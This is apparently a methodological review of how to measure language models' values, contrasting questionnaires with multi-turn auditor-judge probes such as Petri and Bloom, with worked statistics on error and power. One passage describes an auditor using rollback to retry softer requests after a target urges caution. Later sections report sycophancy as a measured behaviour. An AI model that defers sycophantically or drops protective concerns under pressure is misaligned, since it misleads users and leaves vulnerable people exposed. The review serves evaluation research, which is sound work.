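# Reproducibility, cost and statistical power when measuring a language model's values through multi-turn conversations

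## Questionnaires and simulated conversations as two ways to measure a model's values

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to what its users type. People ask these models for advice on jobs, money, children and quarrels, and the replies tend to favour some considerations over others, such as security over adventure or fairness over profit. Researchers call these tendencies the model's values, a term from psychology that need not imply an inner life. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which compared the questionnaire answers of seven models with those of people, makes no claim about the models' psychological states.

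A questionnaire measures a model's values with a fixed set of items and answer options. Each item goes to the model in a prompt (the text the model receives) that does not depend on its earlier answers. An interactive probe uses two more models, an auditor and a judge. The auditor plays a user and talks with the model under test, the target, over several turns, adapting each message to the target's last reply. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it. Both methods produce a number that may differ somewhat from one run to the next. Questions of precision concern how much that number varies and how much it costs to reduce the variation.

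### One questionnaire item

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure ten basic values in people: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. His theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement are easy to pursue together and values on opposite sides conflict. The questionnaire comes in several lengths, and most people finish the 40-item version in four to eight minutes, according to Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. He deliberately avoids tying the items to particular settings because his theory treats values as holding across situations.

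Each item is a short portrait of a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, so they don't have to say outright that they value equality, for example. One portrait for universalism, which covers concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, begins "She thinks it is important that every person in the world be treated equally" and adds that she wants justice even for people she doesn't know (wording from Schwartz's 2023 chapter for the European Social Survey). Respondents choose from six options, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", which the researcher scores from 6 to 1.

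Some people tick "like me" for nearly everything, and others stay in the middle of the scale. Schwartz therefore recommends correcting for each respondent's average answer, for example by subtracting it from each score. The corrected scores show the relative importance of each value, and according to Schwartz, the trade-offs between values influence behaviour.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the same 40-item test to ten language models in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They prompted each model with the instructions, the six numbered options and all the statements in shuffled order, and asked for the answers as a machine-readable list of numbers. In an invented example, a model's answers average 5.0 on the universalism portraits and 4.2 on all 40 items, so its adjusted universalism score is 5.0 − 4.2 = +0.8.

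Researchers who use questionnaires still have to choose the prompt wording, the number of repetitions and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. Huang and colleagues wrote five versions of the prompt. One asked about the model's "personality" or "inclinations", and another asked about its reasoning patterns and replaced "like me" with "aligned with my approach". They ran each version ten times at the lowest possible temperature, for a total of fifty completed questionnaires per model. *Teaching Values to Machines* instead used a temperature of 0.7 and a hundred repetitions of each prompt to get varied answers.

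### The same value in a conversation

A questionnaire item that describes a fair-minded woman puts nothing at stake. Huang and colleagues also had their models choose between actions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit. Across the ten values, the models' questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with those choices, at 0.32 on average (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation for their human participants was only slightly higher, at 0.41. The dilemmas were still multiple-choice questions with a single reply, whereas an interactive probe lets somebody argue with the model's answer.

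In an invented example, again on universalism, the auditor works from a written description called a scenario. A warehouse manager wants a December rota that puts the temporary workers on every night shift, and the auditor has to find out whether the target looks after the interests of those workers, who take no part in the conversation. The auditor, playing the manager, begins: "Can you do me a rota for December? Twelve permanent staff, six temps. Put the temps on all the nights, they never complain." The target writes the rota but adds a note that sharing the night shifts would be fairer, and offers a second version.

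The auditor answers the target's objection by writing that the permanent staff have children, that the temps leave in January anyway, and that the first version will do. If the target had complied without objecting, the auditor might have asked for shorter breaks for the temps as well. The target gives way and sends the first rota without further comment. The judge gives the conversation a 5 on a rubric from 1 (ignores the interests of absent people) to 10 (protects them throughout), citing the early objection and how quickly the target dropped it.

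That score of 5 is for one conversation, meaning one complete run of the scenario from first message to last. In another run, the target might word its objection more firmly, the auditor might give a different excuse, and the conversation would end differently.

### Petri and Bloom

Researchers now seldom build software for simulated conversations from scratch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025, with a pilot that ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version comes with more than 170 ready-made scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, and allows up to 30 turns per conversation by default.

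A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a paragraph telling the auditor what to test (unrelated to the seed of a random number generator). Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes one in which the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans. The auditor first writes the target's system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user speaks. It can also give the target imaginary tools and make up their results. It then sends an opening message saying that the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. The two models then alternate until the auditor ends the conversation or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

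Petri's most unusual feature is rollback, which lets the auditor return the conversation to an earlier point. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back and try a softer request, such as help with a spontaneous road trip. Rollback removes the abandoned branch from the target's context but not from the auditor's. The judge reads every branch, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, and scores each dimension from 1 to 10, citing particular messages. Some dimensions grade the audit itself, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario.

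Rollback helps an auditor find behaviors, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a frequency. A transcript with three branches contains three attempts, and the auditor already had information about what had failed when it made the later ones.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a second tool, also from Anthropic, which starts from a description of one behaviour and works in four stages:

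- Understanding: a model reads the description, along with any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what the evaluation should measure.
- Ideation: a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system message for the target.
- Rollout: the auditor holds the conversations, playing the user and faking any tool results.
- Judgment: the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a further model writes a report on the whole set.

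The main result is usually the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at or above a threshold (7 in the published benchmarks). Bloom generates its scenarios from a seed configuration file, so Gupta and colleagues ask users always to cite that file with their results.

Petri is for exploration, when a researcher doesn't yet know what a model might do, and Bloom is for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. Bloom therefore left out rollback. Meridian Labs has since rebuilt Bloom on top of Petri's auditor and judge. According to its manual, the new version, *Petri Bloom*, keeps rollback off by default and caps a conversation at 15 auditor turns. It stores the generated scenarios as files so later studies can rerun them. Its built-in behaviours include one that is straightforwardly a value, strong concern for animal welfare.

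In the original Bloom, the auditor continues each conversation until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns. An elicitation rate of 30% therefore means that the auditor elicited the behaviour within the turn limit in 30% of conversations. The rate could be much lower for ordinary users, most of whom aren't trying to elicit the behaviour.

### The quantity behind the score

An average score is an estimate of something, and the something needs stating before anyone can ask how good the estimate is. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, a Microsoft system for this kind of audit, set it out for multi-turn conversations. Their unit is the whole transcript. Their population is every transcript that a given test design and conversation procedure would produce with a given target, and the quantity of interest is the expected result over that population. Adapted to a value score,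 this becomes

μ(A, J) = the average score over all scenarios in the population, and over all the conversations each could produce, with auditor A and judge J.

A and J are in the brackets because they are part of the definition. If a researcher replaces the judge, the new average estimates a different quantity, and running more conversations will not remove the difference. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reduces the dependence on a single judge by defining the target quantity as the average score that a whole panel of judges would give, excluding random noise, though the result then depends on which judges are on the panel.

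*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a test from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider universe. Running the same fifty scenarios many times would give a precise estimate of a target model's average on those fifty, but its performance on another fifty would remain uncertain.

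Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), takes the wider view and treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite and unseen population. With Bloom that population is less hypothetical than it sounds: it consists of whatever the ideation stage would write from one configuration file, if someone let it run forever. (Whether those scenarios resemble what real users ask is a separate matter.)

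The questionnaire has fewer sources of variation than a simulated conversation. It uses no auditor or judge, and its forty items stay the same. Results can still vary with the wording of the instructions, the order of the items and chance in the model's answers.

### Standard error and power in eight conversations

Suppose a researcher randomly draws eight scenarios like the warehouse one, runs one conversation from each, and gets the scores 3, 7, 4, 6, 2, 8, 5 and 5.

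The mean is 40 / 8 = 5. With a threshold of 7, the elicitation rate is two in eight, or 25%. The variance measures how widely the scores scatter. It is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores, which gives 28 / 7 = 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 2 points, and is easier to picture because it is a typical distance between a single score and the mean.

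The standard error is the typical distance between the mean of such a sample and the value that unlimited data from the same procedure would give. For independent conversations, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number, here 2 / √8 ≈ 0.71. The 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true average in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the whole study. In large samples, the range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only eight scores, the multiplier rises to about 2.36 because the variance estimate is rough, and the interval runs from 3.3 to 6.7. This interval covers a third of the scale and is compatible with a target that mostly ignores the temps or one that mostly defends them.

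With the same scatter, the mean of a hundred conversations would have a standard error of 0.2 and an interval of about 0.4 points either side. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes four times as many. Miller advises reporting the standard error next to every mean, along with the number of questions.

Most studies are meant to compare two models. A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose two models truly differ by half a point, and a researcher runs a hundred conversations with each, on separately drawn scenarios. With a standard error of 0.2 for each model's mean score, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, so the observed difference must exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That would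 happen only about 42% of the time. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which is also the figure in *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates how many test items a comparison needs. Reaching 80% in this example would take about 250 conversations per model.

Repeating a questionnaire 250 times takes 250 prompts, each answered with forty numbers. Running a probe as many times means 250 conversations of perhaps fifteen turns, in which the auditor and the target write every message and the judge reads them all, so the cost in tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) is far higher. But a probe shows how a model deals with a manager who won't accept the fairer rota, which no portrait can do. On a fixed budget, a researcher can collect many repeatable answers to questions without a setting, or far fewer observations of behaviour in a setting, each of which might have turned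 out differently.

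## How repeatable questionnaires are

Two runs of the same questionnaire prompt can differ only in their answers, which are a number or letter for each item. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of that variation, because the model then always picks its most probable next token. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that repeated runs at this setting agree almost perfectly.

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can read the probability of each answer option directly instead of sampling answers. Suppose a model gives "like me" (5 points) a probability of 0.7 and "somewhat like me" (4 points) a probability of 0.3. A single reading gives its exact expected score, 4.7. Sampling at temperature 1 would take about 84 answers to estimate that score with a standard error of 0.05. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing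 Strategies*, point out that five samples at temperature 0.7 have an 81% chance of missing an option whose probability is 10%. Researchers have to sample closed models such as ChatGPT, which don't expose the full probabilities.

Repeated runs of a questionnaire mostly agree. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire 50 times per condition. All 50 scores were identical for 30% of the combinations of item and condition. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tested 50 models and found that averages repeat better than single answers. When an item was repeated with an identical prompt, the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases. The models' averages over 35 items shared by two different questionnaires correlated at 0.915 between the two.

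Psychologists call agreement between repeated runs test–retest reliability. They also ask for parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between two equivalent versions of a test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies both terms to language models, where a parallel form is a reworded prompt with the same meaning.

A measurement can have perfect test–retest reliability without being accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge model scored the same 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a bad judge that repeated its scores would have had the same coefficient. Similarly, a questionnaire run at temperature 0 can produce the same answers each time without measuring the model's values well.

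### Wording and option order

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave models items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, in 6 to 20 paraphrases each. The distribution of answers sometimes changed depending on whether "God" was capitalised or how "organisation" was spelled.

Shen and colleagues systematically tested such changes, none of which alter the question, on 206 items from the same survey and models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used three prompt styles: a plain instruction, the same instruction plus the start of a reply ("Certainly! I would select option"), and a version with a solved example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the letters, so that "very important" moved from A to D, and replaced the letters with other labels such as 0 to 3.

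For every version they extracted the answer by three methods. One reads the probability of the option's letter, one scores the probability of the whole answer ("A. Strongly agree"), and one samples ten written replies and counts the choices. They then checked how often the top answer changed between versions, and how far the full distribution of answers moved. (A shift from 90/10 to 60/40 leaves the top answer alone but is hardly a stable result.)

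All three methods gave unstable answers. Scoring the whole answer was the most stable on average, and larger models were more stable with every method. Averaging over the three prompt styles did not remove the effect of option order and labels. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to the options, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.93 for changes in the top answer. In many models, "A" with and without a leading space are different tokens, and switching between them could change the top answer on more than half the items.

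Reversing the order of the answer options affected results less in a 2026 study than in a 2025 one. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to a sexism questionnaire and 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a racism questionnaire stayed consistent after the reversal. *AuAu* (2026), which tests for authoritarian leanings and covers newer models such as Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, found that the average score moved by only 0.03 and that the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. The rest may be because the 2025 study checked single answers, while *AuAu* compared averages over many items, where shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The *AuAu* result is therefore more relevant to averaged value scores from current models.

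When a model can see its earlier answers, the order of the questions affects its later ones. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, asked 71 personality items one after another in a single conversation, in 250 shuffled orders, at temperature 0. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Putting each item in a fresh prompt removes the effect of order but not of wording, and paraphrasing added further variation in the larger models. A score that averages several items should also vary less than a single item.

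In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions in seven equivalent wordings and took five samples of each wording. Changing the wording had a larger effect than repeating the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. For example, on one set of questions, Qwen3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer 17.2% of the time when two wordings were compared, and 6.6% of the time when the same wording was repeated. These were factual and mathematical questions, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to values.

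Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, found an even wider gap with survey questions. QSTN is an open-source Python package that runs questionnaires on language models. It can send all the items in one prompt, ask them in sequence, or give each a fresh prompt. It can also automatically reverse options, paraphrase questions, add typing errors or drop the "don't know" option. In one test, models played 7,530 American survey respondents, and the researchers measured the distance between the simulated and real answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance was 13.56 with all items in one prompt and 14.73 with separate prompts. Repeating either version with a different sampler seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens, changed the result by only about 0.01, so repeated runs alone would have made the figure seem precise to the second decimal.

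### Decoding and chain of thought

Greedy decoding, the usual meaning of temperature 0, picks the model's most probable token at each step, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the two on 143 World Values Survey questions with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also compared bare numerical answers with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out its reasoning first.

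One of his measures was the distance between a model and a country's population. He rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's answer and the national average on each question, and averaged the results. By the same measure, the distance between the populations of the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between those of Germany and Iran it is 0.069.

With chain-of-thought prompts and sampling, Mistral 7B's answers were 0.022 from the American public's, about as close as Western countries' answers are to one another. With the same prompts and greedy decoding, the distance was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germany and Iran. Greedy decoding gave the larger distance in all eight combinations of model and prompt type. It was the most repeatable setting but also the least representative, because the single most probable reply can be unlike most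 of what the model would write.

Chain of thought had no consistent effect. With sampling, it brought three of the models closer to American answers but increased EuroLLM's distance from 0.059 to 0.125. Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning generally made answers to personality items more variable, including those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, apparently because a model writes a different justification each time, which leads it to a different score. No fixed correction could convert scores from one setting to another.

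Libovický needed about 100 samples for a stable distance, and several hundred for a measure that compares whole distributions of answers. Most of the earlier studies he lists used one to ten. His samples are whole sessions in which the model sees its previous answers, so the number needed may differ when each item has its own prompt. Taking 100 samples reduces only the error that comes from answers varying between repeated runs.

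### Choosing between more wordings and more repeats

Suppose rewording a questionnaire shifts a model's value score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and repeating the same wording shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher who runs one wording 100 times will calculate a standard error of 0.1 / √100 = 0.01. But the score from that wording typically differs by about 0.5 points from the average over all reasonable wordings, and more repeats won't reduce that difference.

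With W wordings and R repeats of each, the squared standard error of the overall average is

SE² = (wording variance) / W + (repetition variance) / (W × R).

Repeats shrink only the second term. In the example the wording variance is 0.5² = 0.25 and the repetition variance is 0.1² = 0.01, so the same 100 runs give very different precision depending on how the researcher divides them:

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error |
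|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

With these invented variances, Huang and colleagues' design, which runs five prompt versions ten times each, would have a standard error of 0.224. Running each version once would give 0.228 with a tenth as many runs.

The figure of 0.01 is correct for a narrower quantity, the model's score under that exact prompt. A developer who wants to know whether an update changed the answers to a fixed questionnaire may need nothing more. Using the same wordings for every model also helps when comparing models, because any shift that affects all of them equally cancels out.

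The formula treats the wordings as a random draw from all reasonable ones. Five variants by one author are probably too similar to each other and so understate the wording variance. Estimates of that variance from only a few wordings are also imprecise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulated 200 studies with three phrasings each, and the middle 90% of the resulting reliability coefficients ran from 0.667 to 0.988.

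How much error a study can tolerate depends on how far apart the models' scores are, and questionnaire scores can be very close. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave 244 models a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If value scores are similarly close, an error of a few tenths of a point could change how the models rank.

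### Stable scores and other behaviour

Enough wordings and repeats will make a score repeatable, but it may still not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what the researcher says it measures. As an extreme case, Shen and colleagues describe a scoring method that assigns equal probability to every option, which would be perfectly stable but uninformative. *From Prompts to Constructs* makes a similar point, using the phrase "prompt archaeology" for research that uncovers whatever a particular text happens to trigger and mistakes it for a lasting disposition.

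Shen and colleagues also tested whether survey answers predict a model's views on concrete actions. In one scenario for an item on the importance of family, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and the model rates both preparing a room and looking for assisted living nearby. In most cases the ratings correlated with the survey answers at only 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers had already averaged over prompt styles and option formats, so instability across those differences can't be the main reason for the low correlations.

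Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open-weight models in a way that was closer to ordinary use. They took 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five ready-made replies. People had filled in a values questionnaire and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking, which linked particular replies to particular values. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability it assigned to the replies linked to that value. This method involves no sampling, so it is as easy to repeat as a questionnaire.

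The 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and its 21-item version ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Rankings from the reply probabilities had a correlation of 0.31 with the 40-item version and 0.28 with the 21-item version. For the 40-item version, the correlations for single models ranged from −0.08 for Qwen3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B.

Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to questionnaire items that reveal their topic. Models could usually identify which value an item was about (0.69 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) but almost never could for the replies (0.09). A model that recognizes the topic can answer all the items on it alike, however it behaves elsewhere. When the researchers rewrote the items to hide the topic, answers to items on the same trait became clearly less similar on a personality test. On the values questionnaire, the drop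 in similarity was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The low correlations may partly reflect weakness in the probability scores. Scores for replies linked to the same value varied as much as scores for replies grouped at random, so either the models don't favor values consistently or the method is too coarse to detect it. Human ratings of the same replies did cluster by value, which suggests that the replies were not the problem. A model's probability for a reply someone else wrote is also only an indirect measure of what the model would write itself.

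Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, had ten models write their own replies. Each model answered the 40 questionnaire items once, at temperature 0, and then gave 1,440 responses to dilemmas that set one value against another, such as one in which an athlete is about to break a world record when a rival collapses. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 6 on how much it resembled that of a person who holds the value in question.

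The models' priorities changed between the two settings. Relative to the other values, benevolence rose by 0.64 points on average and tradition by 0.78, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 in nine of the ten. Universalism, the value in the warehouse example, fell by 0.53. A model's self-rating was therefore a poor guide to which values it would prioritize when they conflicted.

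These numbers are less precise than one might expect from 1,440 responses, because the comparison uses only the neutral dilemmas, which have no added role, time pressure, or invitation to praise or criticise a value. There are 36 neutral templates in five versions each, which gives 180 responses per model. Universalism appears in six of the templates, so its score is based on 30 responses to six basic situations.

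The questionnaire results come from a single run of one prompt, an unusual one that told the model to compare each portrait with the behavioural guidelines from its training. A different prompt might have produced a different baseline. Agreement among the ten models doesn't rule this out, because they all received the same prompt and it could have shifted their answers in the same direction. Testing five or ten wordings of the questionnaire would have taken little compute compared with the dilemmas, and would have shown how much of the shift was due to the prompt.

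### The case for questionnaires as self-description

Questionnaire scores are still meaningful because they directly measure how a model describes itself when asked, and users do ask. A researcher who has varied the wording can report these self-descriptions with a small standard error.

Training also changes how models describe themselves. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Questionnaire scores for socially approved values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores based on reply probabilities rose in 7 and fell in 5. A questionnaire can therefore show that training changed what a model says about its values, even when its other replies did not change to match.

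People's self-reports also predict behaviour imperfectly. In the Reddit study by Huang and colleagues, they did only slightly better than models' self-reports, so a weak correlation alone doesn't distinguish models from people. Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which models' self-reports tracked their behaviour, and one that disputes the validity of such tests. But in Song and colleagues' data, people tended to identify with replies that matched their questionnaire answers, and this correspondence was much weaker in models. The link seems to vary with the model and the behaviour, so a researcher using questionnaire scores to predict behaviour needs to check it for both.

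## How earlier turns of a conversation change later ones

At every turn of a conversation, a language model receives the transcript so far, including its own replies. This text is its only record of the conversation, so researchers can't put each turn in a fresh prompt, as they can with questionnaire items.

In the warehouse example, suppose the target's first reply in one run calls the rota unfair to the temps, and in another says only that they might prefer a mix. A single randomly chosen word may have caused the difference. From then on, the target's prompt contains its own firm objection only in the first run. The auditor also reads the reply, and might argue with the firm objection but just thank the target for the mild one, so the next user message differs too. After a few turns, the two conversations may share little except their opening message.

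Path dependence is the effect of earlier turns on what the model does in later ones. In an interactive probe, the target's replies affect its later behavior directly, and also indirectly by changing what the auditor says next. Experiments that use a fixed list of user messages measure only the direct effect.

### Lost in conversation

The best-known experiment on this subject tested task performance rather than values. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, mathematics, summarising and three other skills, and split each into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further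 fact per turn. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each format, which came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces were listed in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording involved in splitting the instruction explains little of the drop.

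Each run received a score from 0 to 100. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues calculated the average of the ten scores and two further measures:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, or roughly how well the model does in its best runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between the best and worst runs.

In conversation, models' aptitude fell by 16%, while their unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction, rose by 112% to about 50 points. The paper concludes that conversation mainly makes models less consistent and only slightly less able.

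That conclusion partly follows from how they defined the measures. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so a run scores either 0 or 100, and an instruction with at least two passes and two failures in ten runs has an unreliability of 100. A model with a 90% chance of passing every instruction would get such mixed results on about 26% of them, and a model with a 65% chance would get them on about 91%. A fall in the average alone can therefore raise unreliability a great deal. The 50-point gap is still a fair measure of how much one run can differ from the next, which matters to anyone planning to run each scenario only once.

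Setting the temperature to 0 reduced unreliability much less in conversation than in single prompts. With the full instruction in one message, it cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In conversation, about 30 points remained even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. In practice, a model's outputs still vary slightly at this setting, and a small early difference can grow over several turns.

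Newer models also lose performance in conversation, though the best of them lose less. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models in September 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, and by 0.193 for the older GPT-4o and 0.224 for the small Qwen3 14B. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. But in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users changed what they wanted partway through, and accuracy fell by up to about 30%.

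### Replacing the target's earlier replies

When a model does worse in a conversation, the cause could be its own earlier replies or receiving the information in pieces. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the replies by editing finished transcripts. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", resent the recorded user messages, and had the model generate its final answer again.

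The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the edit had larger effects in both directions. On the pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. It helped most when the task was to call software functions and hurt performance in programming, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful code. The effect was nearly the same when the researchers repeated the placeholder to match the length of the original reply, so the shorter transcript didn't cause the change.

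They then took 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies to the same user messages. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Across all positions, replacing the reply made no difference in 57.6% of cases, improved the result in 31.5% and worsened it in 10.8%. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted the effect of replacing it.

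The 63.7% figure is probably partly due to chance. The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly once, and trying about six replacements in each gave the model about six new chances to succeed. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice more at temperature 0, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

Replaying recorded messages can also standardise a test, but it omits the auditor's side of path dependence. If the target's first reply had really been different, a live auditor would have answered it differently, which could have enlarged or cancelled the effect.

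Another study of tasks suggests why one bad reply can make later ones worse. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's final answer usually followed the reasoning of its previous reply closely, and did so about equally whether the conversation ended well or badly. Using GPT-4o to identify where errors began, the researchers traced 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. They had selected problems that the tested model could usually solve in one turn, so they would have seen fewer errors that arose only at the end.

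### A Markov model of persistence

To estimate how much information a conversation contains, a researcher needs to know how strongly a behaviour in one turn predicts the same behaviour in the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this for three behaviours:

- refusal, mostly of harmful requests
- sycophancy, here meaning that the model defers to the user's view about which answer is right
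- hallucination, which they define broadly enough to include any wrong answer

Of these, refusal is the closest to a value, because it involves a judgement about what the model ought to do. The other two concern how accurately the model answers factual questions.

The researchers used two datasets per behaviour and three open-weight models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. For each combination, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, in which the user asked ready-made questions and did not react to the answers. They labelled each reply as showing the behaviour or not by searching for typical phrases or the correct answer. A manual check found errors in 6.5% of these labels.

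They treated the resulting sequences as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. With two states there are four probabilities, which form a transition matrix. For SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the averages over the three models were:

| | Refuses next | Complies next |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After complying | 0.33 | 0.67 |

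If the previous turn carried no information about the next one, the two rows would be identical and the trace (the sum of the diagonal from top left to bottom right) would be 1. A trace of 2 would mean the model never changed state. Here the trace is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57.

A two-state transition matrix has two eigenvalues, which describe how the chain behaves over many steps. One is always 1. The other, λ, equals the trace minus 1, which is 0.57 here. It is also the difference between the model's probability of refusing when it has just refused (0.90) and when it has just complied (0.33).

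The difference shrinks by the same factor with each further turn. It is 0.57² ≈ 0.32, or 32 points, after two turns and 6 points after five. After ten turns it is less than half a point, so the starting point has almost no effect. The refusal rate approaches 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10) ≈ 77% from any starting point.

Refusal was the most persistent behaviour, with traces of 1.57 and 1.59 on its two datasets. Sycophancy had traces of 1.33 and 1.14, and hallucination had traces of 1.13 and 1.12. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave broadly similar results on the sycophancy and hallucination datasets, with traces between 0.99 and 1.40. Simhi and colleagues did not test refusal in these two models because their providers filter some requests before the model answers.

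### Persistence that comes from the questions

A high trace doesn't show that the model's own replies cause the persistence. Simhi and colleagues built each conversation by starting with a random question and repeatedly adding the most similar one that remained. Two similar harmful requests may both get a refusal simply because both deserve one.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model with no memory refuses 90% of requests of one type and 10% of another. The two types are equally common, and each request is followed by one of the same type. After a refusal, there is a 90% chance that the requests are of the type the model usually refuses, so the probability that it refuses the next one is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability that it complies again after complying once is also 0.82. The trace, which is the sum of these two probabilities, is 1.64.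 This is higher than any average in the study, although no reply has influenced another.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the questions in random order, the traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04 for refusal, and to 1.00 and 1.01 for hallucination. They conclude that a model's history influences it mainly when the conversation stays on one topic. But similarity between neighbouring questions would produce persistence even in a model without memory, and shuffling removes that similarity too, so the result fits either explanation.

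A further test comes closer to separating the influence of earlier replies from that of similar questions. Using Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took questions that had received both kinds of answer and compared replies to the same question after different previous states. The two diagonal probabilities add up to about 1.17 and 1.05 for the refusal datasets. Earlier replies therefore seem to influence later ones, but similar questions probably account for much of the original 1.57 and 1.59. The evidence covers only one model and questions it answered both ways. Asking the model the same questions in the same order, but in separate prompts, would test this directly, because any remaining persistence would have to come from the questions.

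### The effective number of turns

When two turns are similar, the second adds less to the precision of an average than an independent turn would. It hardly matters whether the similarity comes from memory of earlier turns or from similar questions.

Suppose a chain has reached its long-run rate p. The correlation between two turns that are k steps apart is then λᵏ, and the variance of the average over n turns is

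Var = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) λᵏ], where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1.

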